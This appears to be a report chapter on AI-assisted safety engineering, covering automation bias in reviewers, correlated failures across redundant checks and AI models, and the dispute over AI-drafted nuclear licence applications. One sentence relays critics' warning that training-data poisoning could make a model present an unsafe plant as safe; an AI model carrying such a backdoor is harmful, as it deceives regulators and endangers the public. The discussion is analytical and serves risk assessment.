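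Some of this may not carry over to ordinary work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Most of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer, or experts on tasks unlike their own. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did realistic tasks. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public, and found that the two groups followed wrong advice at rates of only 9.0% and 3.9%. That study could not measure errors of omission, because nobody had the chance to spot a problem before receiving advice.

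A trial in real clinics is also somewhat reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians who had received a chatbot's assessment with notes by physicians who had not. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, so the physicians did not simply copy the chatbot. But the comparison pools all cases and doesn't show what physicians did when the chatbot was wrong.

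Unlike all these groups, engineers who review a safety document usually have days or weeks, and can repeat a calculation if they want to. But checking is harder for them, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that automation bias grows with the difficulty of verifying an answer. Stein, who writes about nuclear safety reviews, accepts that slow work removes some of the pressure to take shortcuts. He worries more about habit, since a reviewer who has read 95 good drafts in a row has learned that checking is usually unnecessary. He also acknowledges that direct evidence from nuclear review is limited, and an hour-long experiment cannot show how reviewers behave after two years.

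### Siddique's model of AI-first review

Siddique has tried to turn these effects into arithmetic for hazard analysis. His main case is the common one in which an AI tool writes the draft and people then review it. He lists four influences on the reviewer and gives each a factor, where 1 would mean no effect:

- Framing (0.8): the draft's categories narrow the range of hazards that the reviewer considers.
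- Attention (0.3): the reviewer spends about 70% of the effort on verifying what the tool wrote, which leaves 30% for finding what it missed.
- Confidence (0.7): reviewers doubt themselves when they find a hazard that the tool did not list, and drop about 30% of these.
- Time (0.6): managers see a draft appear in minutes and cut the time for analysis from, say, 40 hours to 24.

Multiplied together, the factors give s = 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.10, so the reviewer keeps about a tenth of their normal ability to find what the tool missed. If the tool finds a share a of all hazards, a person working alone finds a share h, and k people review the draft, the expected share found is

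Q = a + (1 − a) × [1 − (1 − s × h)ᵏ]

If a tool finds 65% of errors and one reviewer working alone finds 85%, the two together find only 68%. The reviewer catches just 8.6% of the 35% that the tool misses, so the combined rate is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086 = 0.68.

Siddique states that the factors are illustrative and that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The result depends almost entirely on their values. The same formula gives 95% if all four are 1, but 84.5%, about what the person would find alone, if all four are 0.9. The example therefore shows how several moderate influences could combine to cause a large loss, but it doesn't provide evidence that this happens in practice.

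The published calculations also contain a mistake and a misleading comparison. Siddique gives 74% as the share that the tool must find for AI-first review to do no harm. His formula for this threshold is

a ≥ h × (1 − s) / (1 − s × h)

which comes to 0.84 with his own numbers. A tool that finds 74% would bring the total to only 76%, well below the 85% that the person finds alone. So the model is harsher on AI-first review than the paper states. If the reviewer adds so little, the tool has to be almost as good as the person.

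The paper compares AI-first review with separate work, in which the people and the tool each make their own list and somebody merges them. It gives 88% for separate work and 68% for AI-first review, but it assumes three people for the first figure and only one for the second. With one person in each arrangement, the figures are 84% and 68%. With three, they are 88% and 73%. Separate work still comes out well ahead, but by 15 or 16 points rather than 20.

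Under his assumptions, the true figure must be at least 85%, not 84%, because the person finds 85% alone and merging two lists can't remove anything from either. The formula for separate work gives a lower figure because it assumes that everyone misses 12% of the hazards for shared reasons, then adds all the person's ordinary misses as if they were unrelated to these.

The model probably makes AI-first review look worse than it is in two other ways. Its attention factor assumes that the number of hazards found is proportional to effort, so 30% of the effort finds 30% as many, but people tend to find the easy ones early. The model also predicts a large loss whenever the tool is clearly weaker than the person, and the experiment with 29 developers did not detect one. However, the model is too generous to AI-first review in another way, because it counts only missed hazards and assumes that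 reviewers keep every correct entry and remove every wrong one. If a reviewer accepted an invented relief valve, for example, the score would not fall.

### Who should go first

Developers seem to like having the AI review code before they do. In an experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, reported in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers tried one tool that presented its review at the start and another that answered questions on demand. They mostly preferred the first, depending on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. AI-first review also found more minor issues in the experiment with planted defects. The main evidence against AI-first review is the mammogram study, along with the developers' habit of looking where ChatGPT had pointed.

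If people do their own analysis before they see the tool's draft, the draft cannot anchor them. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that people rely less on wrong advice when they have to decide before seeing it. In Siddique's model, the person finds 85% and the tool then searches for gaps, which raises the total to 90%. The gain is small because he assumes that the person's list narrows the tool's search and that the person accepts only 70% of what the tool adds. Even 70% may be optimistic, given how little use the 50 physicians made of a better LLM. Going first also takes as long as an unaided analysis, so a firm that bought the tool to save hours will be tempted to skip this step.

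If the engineer and the tool make separate lists, neither is anchored by the other's, but this takes at least as long and somebody has to merge the lists. The person merging them can see which entries only the tool or only the engineer found, and recheck them. Siddique calls for studies that test safety engineers under each of these arrangements and count the hazards they find, which would settle much of this.

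### Tired and hurried reviewers

These comparisons assume an alert engineer with enough time, but many reviewers were already tired or rushed before AI tools were available. Radpour (2026) makes this argument about laboratory safety in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*. If a person spots 80% of hazards and an AI tool spots 70%, both miss the same hazard 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of the time, so together they find 94%. On a night shift, the person may spot only 50%, and the tool would raise the total to 85%.

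These projections hold only if the person and the tool miss hazards independently. Radpour acknowledges that people who defer to the tool break this condition. His main point still holds even under Siddique's pessimistic formula. For a tired reviewer who would find 50% of hazards alone, the detection rate the tool needs to match that result falls to 47%, and a tool that finds 65% brings the total to 67%. In this model, AI-first review does harm only when the person would have done better than the tool.

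Time pressure also changes the ranking of the arrangements. In the published figures, Siddique applies the time factor only to AI-first review. The table shows results with the factor applied to none of the arrangements and then to all of them, with one engineer in each case.

| Arrangement | Hazards found with full time | Hazards found in a hurry |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 85% | 51% |
| AI tool first | 70% | 68% |
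| Separate lists | 84% | 76% |
| Engineer first | 90% | 67% |

Letting the engineer go first works best when there is full time, but in a hurry it works no better than letting the tool go first, because most of its advantage came from the engineer's own thorough list. The numbers and the factors behind them are hypothetical, but they suggest that requiring people to go first helps little unless the schedule gives them enough time.

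Time pressure may also affect which mistakes get corrected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort and when they viewed AI more favourably. Changing a wrong stopping time in a finished safety case takes much more effort than changing a label, because it means redoing the calculation, the settings and the test.

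The developers who received a complete list of defects took as long as those who received no list, but a manager who sees a draft appear in minutes may still expect a shorter review. If the manager cuts the schedule from 40 hours to 24, reviewers will probably still check most of what the draft contains, because other people can see that work, and spend less time looking for what is missing.

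## When backups and checks share the same mistake

Since one reviewer will miss some mistakes, engineers usually add a second reviewer, a test or another AI tool. They also install backups for hardware whose failure would be dangerous. This practice, called redundancy, works very well as long as the backup fails for different reasons from whatever it backs up.

Suppose the pump has two automatic shutdowns, each with its own sensor, computer and switch, but both sensors sit on the same small branch pipe. If the branch clogs, both sensors keep reading 10 bar while the real pressure climbs, and neither shutdown triggers. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly independent parts or checks fail for the same reason.

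The beta-factor model is a simple way to allow for this. It assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures has a shared cause and disables all the channels at once, while the rest are independent. If one channel fails with probability q when it is needed, all n channels fail with a probability of about

βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

For hardware, engineers often assume a β between 1% and 10%. With q = 1% and β = 10%, the results are:

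| Channels | All fail, if no causes are shared | All fail, if β = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 |

The second channel makes the system about nine times safer instead of a hundred times, and a third reduces the remaining risk by only 7%. Moving one of the two sensors to its own branch would probably help more than adding a third sensor. If that halved β, the risk with two channels would fall by 45%. The model is crude, since a real shared cause may disable only some of the channels, and β is usually an educated guess.

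The same arithmetic applies to checks on documents. Suppose a set of design documents contains 100 errors, and three independent checks each catch 80% of them. That leaves 100 × 0.2³ = 0.8 errors. Now suppose 15 of the errors are invisible to all three checks, perhaps because all three work from the same incomplete requirement. Each check still catches 80 errors, now out of the 85 visible ones. Together, the three checks remove practically all the visible errors, and about 15 errors remain.

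Measuring the checks one at a time would not reveal the problem, because each finds 80% of the errors in both cases. Comparing their findings would be misleading. Two of the checks would find about 75 errors in common, so the fish-counting method described under hazard analysis would estimate the total at 80 × 80 ÷ 75, or about 85, and an engineer would conclude that hardly any were left.

### Two identical units on Ariane 5

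The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, because a backup had the same fault as the unit it backed up. This account follows the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996).

The rocket had two inertial reference units, which measured its orientation and movement. One supplied the main computer while the other ran alongside, ready to take over. They had identical hardware and software, and the software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One part of it aligned the unit before launch. This served no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds because that had made it possible to restart an interrupted Ariane 4 countdown quickly. (Ariane 4 needed this once, in 1989.)

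The alignment program calculated a number that depended on horizontal speed and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number stayed well below this limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast, and the number exceeded the limit about 30 seconds after lift-off. The backup unit's software treated this as a failure and shut its processor down. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later and sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket broke up.

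Shutting down a processor is sensible when a chip fails at random, because the other unit takes over. The board found that the programme's engineers had planned only for random hardware failures. When two units run the same software on nearly the same inputs, β, the share of failures that affect both units, is practically 1 for a software fault. Both units shut down because of a number that nobody needed, although their hardware was working perfectly.

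The checks failed together too, because everyone had a technically defensible reason to rely on an earlier one. Engineers had found seven variables that might exceed their limits, but they protected only four, to save processor time. They reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large margin, and partners at several contractual levels agreed. The partners also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification, so the supplier never tested a unit with it. Simulations of the whole flight control system could have exposed the fault, but they used a software stand-in for the units, partly because the units were already considered fully qualified.

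The board acknowledged that the reviewers had caught thousands of other problems and that faults like this one are hard to find. It recommended bringing in reviewers from outside the project and asking them to judge the substance of the arguments instead of confirming that verification had taken place.

### Programs by different authors

One remedy is N-version programming, in which different teams write the software for each channel from the same specification. The programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. A mistake by one team is outvoted unless another team has made a mistake that shows up on the same input.

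In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and told them not to discuss the task. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million inputs and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

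Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was only 700 per million. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If failures had been independent, at least two programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. To test whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can calculate the angle at one of them and check whether it is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot to check for 180 degrees. One of their programs failed 231 times because of this, including all 37 times that another did. The program written by the most experienced real-time programmer in the group also shared several faults with others.

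Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and some of his former students objected that the programming process had been casual and the problem too small. They pointed to a study of their own in which only one pair of faults was identical among the 82 they removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that two programs can fail on the same input because of quite different faults, and that the UCLA papers had never tested for independence. A NASA-led group, which included one of the critics, then did test for it with 20 programs from four universities and also rejected it. (Its report is *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*.)

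Knight and Leveson were probably right that separately written programs do not fail independently, but their own data still give the method some support. They report that groups of three programs failed about 40 times per million, against 700 for a single program, so voting cut the failure rate by a factor of about 17. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have given about 1 per million. Someone who multiplied the probabilities would therefore have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of about 40. The two sides' experiments also left open whether spending the same money on testing would have done more good.

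An error of that size matters most to engineers who must show a failure rate of one in a billion. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such low rates, and that the other arguments for assuming it are too weak to replace one.

### The same experiment with coding agents

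*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI tools as the programmers. It used the 1986 specification, five coding agents running 23 models, and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those never failed on a million inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

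Most of these joint failures came from one mistake in geometry. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points lie almost in a line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that contains them. The mistake appeared in programs written in different languages by models from different companies.

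Ron and colleagues also tried every group of three programs. Voting cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that the method is useful with coding agents. But one bad program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the 387. Without it, the single-program average is about 173, so voting did much less against the mistake that many programs shared. The groups that failed had 416 failures on average and never more than 419, which suggests that in nearly all of them at least two programs had made the same mistake.

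*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a broader test of twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the expected gain. Asking a model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference. The programs were also more likely to fail together on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. This is a concern for safety functions, which mostly have to act when something is outside its normal range. Most of the models were small or older, and the problems came from programming contests, so the exact percentages may not apply to control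 code.

### When one model checks another

LLMs also share mistakes when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

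Better models therefore make fewer mistakes, but a larger fraction of those mistakes may be common to all of them. Some of this agreement is probably harmless, because large question sets contain a few wrong answer keys, and two good models will both be marked wrong for giving the same right answer. Multiple-choice questions also leave few ways to be wrong, so wrong answers are more likely to match. If two models instead each invented a stopping time for the pump, they might write 3 seconds and 4 seconds, and the difference would alert an engineer.

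When one model checks another, it matters both how often they are wrong on the same item and how often their wrong answers match. In an invented example, two models each look up 1,000 values and get 100 wrong:

| | Independent mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both models wrong | 10 values | 50 values |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 33% | 60% |
| Wrong values that look confirmed | About 3 | 30 |
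| Disagreements for an engineer to resolve | About 187 | 120 |

When the tools share mistakes, ten times as many wrong values look confirmed, yet the engineer sees fewer disagreements and may well conclude that the tools are more reliable. Kim and colleagues found a related effect when they used one LLM to grade others. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own.

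A vote among more models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the others often outvoted it. Law is very different from pump design, but both depend on details of national rules that may be rare in training data.

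The problem is worse for hazard analysis than these figures suggest, because when two LLMs both omit a hazard, such as the closed valve, there are no conflicting answers for anyone to notice. Agreement between two hazard lists is also hard to measure. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* originally compared entries by their identifiers and reported total disagreement whenever two models named the same controller differently. Its later method, which compares words, still finds 43 to 61 percentage points less agreement than one that compares meanings. A firm could therefore report high or low agreement between its models by choosing how to match the entries.

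### Checks that fail for different reasons

Mixing models helps somewhat, as the gap between 24% and 44% in the study by Nogueira and colleagues suggests. The least correlated pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, failed together much less often than pairs of weaker models. But the quality of the programs also matters. The groups of five programs from a single model were fully correct 94% of the time, compared with 91% for the mixed groups, so replacing a strong model with a weak one for variety can do more harm than good.

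Adding a different kind of check can catch more errors than adding another good check of the same kind. In the example with 15 hidden errors, two of the checks leave about 15.3 errors, and a third of the same kind removes only the 0.3 that aren't hidden. If the engineers instead add a much weaker check that catches only 40% of errors, hidden or not, about 9 remain. Running control code on a simulated plant is a check of this sort, and a hand calculation at Sleipner might have been one too.

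Engineers can also compare two versions of a program to detect mistakes, instead of having versions vote. Knight and Leveson mention the Airbus A310, where two different programs controlled the slats and flaps and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. Swedish railways ran two programs around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. Two programs are enough because the comparison doesn't need to show which one is right. But the system must have a safe state to fall back on (a pump, for example, could stop), and the method still misses any mistake that gives both programs the same wrong output.

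Writing several versions of a program doesn't help if the requirement is wrong, because every version will follow it. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that the software met its safety requirements. Engineers traced the software-related accidents to the requirements or the hazard analysis behind them. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the designers had not dealt properly with the failure of a single sensor. If that pattern holds for AI-assisted work, a second, separate hazard analysis may be a better use of effort than a second program.

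### One mistake across an industry

Separate plants or buildings can also share a mistake, for example when a structural analysis program has wrong data for a steel section. If 1,000 plants each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a dangerous failure per year, and the causes are unrelated, there will be about one failure a year, and almost never ten or more. If instead all the plants use the same AI tool, and the only danger is a mistake in it that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of making every plant fail, the average is still one failure a year. But in most years no plant fails, and very rarely all 1,000 fail in the same year.

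Each plant's risk is the same in both cases, so the difference would not appear in any of the 1,000 safety cases. The public would notice it, because emergency services, spare parts and neighbouring power stations are sufficient for one failure but not for hundreds at once. A shared design mistake would rarely cause failures everywhere on the same day, though one storm might expose it in every building in a region. Software updates can cause widespread failures faster. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed millions of Windows computers within hours. Bloomfield and Rushby cite this incident as a reason to assess the way AI companies distribute updates as a separate risk.

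A widely used tool also has more users to find its faults. If every firm wrote its own program, there would be many more faults in total and fewer people looking for each one. Individual firms therefore have good reason to choose the most popular tool, even if the industry as a whole would be safer with three or four tools in use.

Having several suppliers may not be enough, however. Kim and colleagues simulated hiring by 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants. If the firms had ranked people independently, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm picked an LLM at random from a set of 20 to rank applicants, around 20% received none. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment with engineering designs, but a flaw that gets past one firm's AI checker may get past most of the others, possibly including the one a regulator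 uses to review the firm's application.

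## The dispute over AI-written documents in nuclear licensing

People in the nuclear industry argue more openly than most about whether AI tools should write safety documents. American reactor developers already use them to draft licence applications, with encouragement from the US Department of Energy. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) argues that using AI this way endangers the public. The report was written for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, has to judge the applications however the companies wrote them.

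### What a safety analysis report has to show

Anyone who wants to build or run a commercial power reactor in the United States normally has to send the NRC a safety analysis report. The report must give reasonable assurance that the plant adequately protects the public. According to Guerra and Khlaaf, the NRC wants to know what can go wrong, how likely it is, what the consequences would be and how well the plant needs to perform.

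For a broken cooling pipe, engineers have to show how fast the water escapes, how soon the emergency pumps start, how hot the fuel gets and how far that is below the temperature at which it fails. They analyse a fixed set of such accidents, which the plant must withstand without harming anyone, and estimate the probability of rarer, worse ones. Some of the results become operating limits that the plant must follow for decades.

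Writing licensing documents forces people to learn things about the plant. An engineer who has to explain why one emergency pump is enough while the other is under repair may discover that both get their power through the same cable. British rules explicitly require operators to "demonstrate effective understanding and control of the hazards" at their site. In Guerra and Khlaaf's view, the people responsible for the risks come to understand them by producing the document, which is mainly a record of that understanding.

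Guerra and Khlaaf give the example of Oklo, a reactor start-up. The NRC rejected its application in 2022 because the company had not supplied enough information, even after several requests and public meetings. Guerra and Khlaaf conclude that Oklo did not understand what an application requires. If an LLM had filled the gaps with fluent text, the NRC might have taken longer to notice.

### What plants already use

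Most American nuclear plants now have an AI tool for paperwork. IEEE Spectrum reported in October 2026 that developers had offered AI tools to nearly all of the country's 94 reactors that year and that most had accepted, according to extracts in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). One supplier, Nuclearn, claims to have more than 65 American partners.

The most widely available tool is NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, which the start-up Atomic Canyon launched in August 2026 after a six-month pilot. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*, one part answers questions using regulatory guides and industry standards, and another searches records of past problems at plants. Its search model was trained on more than 53 million pages of NRC data and searches for related meanings as well as matching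 words.

As with hazard lists, the most dangerous mistake is probably an omission, which here means that the search misses a past failure. The World Nuclear News article relies mostly on the company's own account and gives no figure for how often this happens.

Plant staff also write a condition report whenever somebody notices a problem, from a crack in the pavement to a fault in the reactor. Somebody then has to decide how urgent each report is and who should deal with it, and AI tools can do this sorting automatically.

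Suppose a worker reports water on the floor beside a pump. The tool classifies this as a cleaning job, and a cleaner mops up and closes the report. But the water came from a leaking seal on one of the plant's two emergency cooling pumps, and that pump would not work in an accident. American licences commonly let a plant run for about three days with one such pump out of action. If the report had gone to the control room, the three-day limit would have started and mechanics would have replaced the seal. Instead, they find the leak at a routine test 30 days later, so the plant has relied on a single pump for about ten times as long as its licence allows. Engineers who look for patterns in pump faults will also miss this one, because it is filed under cleaning.

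As with the car hazard ratings, overall accuracy is a poor measure of this risk, because a tool that labeled every report routine would usually be right. People also misroute reports, so a plant would need to compare the share of urgent reports its staff catch with the share the tool catches.

### The 208-page demonstration

AI tools also draft parts of licence applications. Axios' *Microsoft, Google and others seek to flip the nuclear-AI script* (2025) reported that Idaho National Laboratory agreed in July 2025 to use a Microsoft tool to generate safety analysis reports. According to Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026), Bill Gates said in October 2026 that TerraPower, the reactor company he founded, uses AI to check its plans and designs and to help with NRC permits.

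The best-documented case is a demonstration that the Department of Energy (2026) announced on 26 March 2026. Its team used Gordian, a tool from the company Everstar, to convert a preliminary safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor into the format of an NRC application. The department can authorise test reactors itself, but a developer that later wants to sell the design must also satisfy the NRC. Gordian produced 208 pages in one day, which would typically take a team of people four to six weeks.

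Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) shows that the 208 pages were chapter 5 of an application. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* describes them as a licence application and lists the NRC among the partners, but the department's announcement does neither. Gordian searched three safety documents written by specialists, NRC records and federal regulations for relevant passages, then wrote text that cited them. It followed step-by-step instructions written by experts, which set out what each section needed, allowed only statements with a source and required the tool to check its own work.

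An expert then reviewed the result for accuracy, missing information, consistency and grammar. The department reported that the draft showed "quality, rigor, and depth". The reviewer called it consistent with a "Revision 0 document", the first issue of a document that engineers expect to revise. This assessment is favourable, but it doesn't show how many corrections the draft needed. The department has not published an error rate in either account, and it was still developing a scoring system for Gordian.

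Gordian also flagged missing, derived and inconsistent information in its source documents, which could be very useful to an applicant. The department has not listed these items or any that the tool overlooked. A spokesperson told Nuclear News that the draft was incomplete because the preliminary analysis was incomplete, not because the tool failed. This is fair, but the demonstration can show only a limited amount about the tool, because people had already done most of the safety reasoning and Gordian rearranged it for a different reader.

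The spokesperson did acknowledge that Gordian had trouble distinguishing a quantity's safety limit from its operating range. If an application for the earlier pump listed 16 bar, the most its pipe can bear, as the top of the normal range, operators could follow the application exactly and have no safety margin left.

### The case for a ban

Guerra and Khlaaf support nuclear power, according to AI Now Institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI to Build Nuclear Power Plants*, and Guerra attributes its good safety record partly to the time people spend on licensing. But both worry that a company could obtain a complete application without having anyone who can defend it. They point to a Microsoft proposal in which a user asks an OpenAI model to describe a picture from a plant's licence renewal. They argue that a qualified engineer would not need to ask, and that only qualified engineers should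 be working on the application.

Guerra and Khlaaf also doubt that the text would be accurate. In a test by OpenAI, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude both answered fewer than half of a set of short factual questions correctly, while nuclear systems need a reliability of 95 to 99%. Reviewers would struggle to find subtle errors in convincing text, partly because of automation bias, and careful checking could take longer than writing without AI. They also warn about security. An attacker could tamper with a model's training data so that the model makes an unsafe plant look safe, and reactor designs given to a commercial AI company could help someone build weapons.

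The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* builds on these objections to demand that the federal government prohibit generative AI throughout the permitting process.

### Human validation, citations and no access to controls

Supporters reply that people remain in charge. The Department of Energy says that in its approach, experts design, AI accelerates and experts validate. Jackson Harter, a scientist at Idaho National Laboratory, told Cowboy State Daily that AI gets a draft perhaps 70 to 90% of the way, and that the expert has to examine it and is ultimately responsible for it. These rules are reasonable, but the experiments with pilots, programmers and doctors give some reason to doubt that reviewers always follow them. Nobody has published equivalent results for Gordian's reviewer.

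Citations help catch invented numbers, because a reviewer can check the source. They help much less when a number is real but misapplied. The citation would still be genuine if the tool took a stopping time of 3 seconds from the wrong pump's data sheet, or presented a safety limit as an operating range.

The third reply is that the tools stay away from the plant itself. IEEE Spectrum reported that the models from Nuclearn and Atomic Canyon "report to humans" and have no role in plant operations. This rules out the fastest kind of accident, in which an AI tool moves the wrong valve. A wrong operating limit can still get from the paperwork into the control room, only more slowly. (The separation may not last, since 404 Media reported that a department official has presented plans for under 5% human intervention in normal operation.)

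### Which claims rest on measurements

The critics' accuracy figures are weaker evidence than they appear. OpenAI's test asked models to recall isolated facts, and the researchers deliberately chose questions that a model of the time got wrong. Gordian works from the source documents, and copying a value from a page is much easier than recalling it. The tested models also date from 2024. The 95 to 99% figure measures how often equipment works, not the share of questions a model answers correctly.

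This doesn't mean that specialised tools are accurate. Atomic Canyon trained its own model because the commercial ones it tried handled nuclear terms poorly, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which provided the computing power. General models may therefore do worse on plant documents than on ordinary text, while a tool with good training and the right sources may do much better. General error rates can't show how accurate a particular tool will be on plant documents.

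Most of the supporters' figures don't measure accuracy, and some aren't measurements at all. Harter's 70 to 90% is an impression. The department cites a study that found AI could *potentially* cut drafting and review times by up to half. Microsoft claims that the tools it sells cut the permitting work of the reactor company Aalo Atomics by 92% and save it an estimated $80 million a year, as Thubron reports in *Microsoft and Nvidia announce AI partnership to fast-track nuclear power plants*. If both numbers describe the same work, Aalo would otherwise be spending about $87 million a year on it, which is a lot for a start-up and enough to pay nearly 350 engineers $250,000 each.

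Guerra and Khlaaf claim that checking would cancel the time saved, based partly on an experiment by the research group METR in which AI tools from early 2025 made experienced programmers 19% slower. Licensing is different work, and a rough calculation suggests that the saving is fairly robust. If one reviewer checks two pages an hour against their sources, the 208 pages take 104 hours, or 13 working days.

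| | Drafting | Checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People write the draft | 20 to 30 days | 13 days | 33 to 43 days |
| AI tool writes it, same checking | 1 day | 13 days | 14 days |
| AI tool writes it, twice the checking | 1 day | 26 days | 27 days |

The AI draft loses its advantage only if checking it takes roughly two and a half to three times as long as checking a human one. The calculation leaves out the time experts spent writing Gordian's instructions, though they can reuse them. It also assumes managers don't cut the time for checking.

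The argument about understanding is plausible but harder to test, and Guerra and Khlaaf offer no measurements to support it. Operators already hire consultants to write parts of their applications, so some understanding may have been lost before AI tools arrived. The objection also applies more strongly to a tool that drafts the first safety analysis than to one that reformats an analysis people have finished. A complete ban would treat both alike, and it would probably also stop engineers from asking a model what their own draft has missed, which is one of the better uses of LLMs in hazard analysis.

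### The regulator's own use of AI

The NRC has adopted AI more cautiously than many federal agencies. Its latest inventory lists only four uses, including Microsoft's Copilot and an in-house tool called SimplifAI, according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*. The agency is exploring other uses in licensing, rulemaking and inspections. Caroline Carusone, who became its chief AI officer in June 2026, said at a workshop that September that she wants technical reviewers to find relevant information faster without reducing the quality or independence of the NRC's decisions.

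Carusone said that when applicants use AI, the NRC needs to understand what a tool does, what evidence supports it and how it could fail, and does not need to decide whether AI is good or bad. This position is sensible, but it is not yet a rule about what applicants must disclose or prove. The NRC planned to publish a new AI strategy within months.

The agency also reorganised its technology office in June, brought its data analysts into one branch and placed technical staff in its programme offices. FedScoop gives no staff numbers, so it is unclear whether the NRC has enough reviewers for more applications. A 2025 executive order also shortened the agency's time to reach a final decision on a new reactor to 18 months, as Axios' *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing* (2025) reported. Trey Lauderdale, who runs Atomic Canyon, told Axios that both the NRC and the industry will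 need AI to meet such deadlines.

When NRC reviewers find something unclear in an application, they send the applicant a formal request for additional information. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026) proposes a system in which AI agents for both sides carry out a full round of requests and answers, and demonstrates it on part of an advanced reactor. This could save months of clerical delay. But the NRC also uses these requests to find out whether a company understands its own plant, as it did with Oklo, and an agent could answer well even if the company does not. If both sides' agents run on similar models, the NRC's agent may also miss what the applicant's agent left out.

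### What a fair trial would compare

Two benchmarks test what models know about nuclear power. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) holds a model to the same 80% pass mark as human operators, and *NuclearQAv2* (2026) tests knowledge of nuclear science. Neither tests whether a model can distinguish a safety limit from an operating range throughout 208 pages. *AI for Interpreting Nuclear Power Plant Documents for Power Uprates*, by Mapes, Giraud and colleagues, is closer to the work of reading licensing documents. It examines which steps in reading a plant's technical specifications LLMs can automate, and what goes wrong.

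Guerra and Khlaaf cite a NASA literature review by Graydon and Lehman that found no study of what different ways of producing safety arguments cost, or of how automation affects the people who supervise it. A trial could measure both. Researchers would plant faults in a set of source documents, such as contradictory values, a limit from another reactor and a missing accident, and give the same set to several teams. Some teams would write the chapter themselves, some would correct an AI draft, and some would write first and then ask the AI tool to find gaps. Reviewers who did not know how each chapter was produced would count the remaining faults, and the researchers would record everyone's hours, including preparation and checking.

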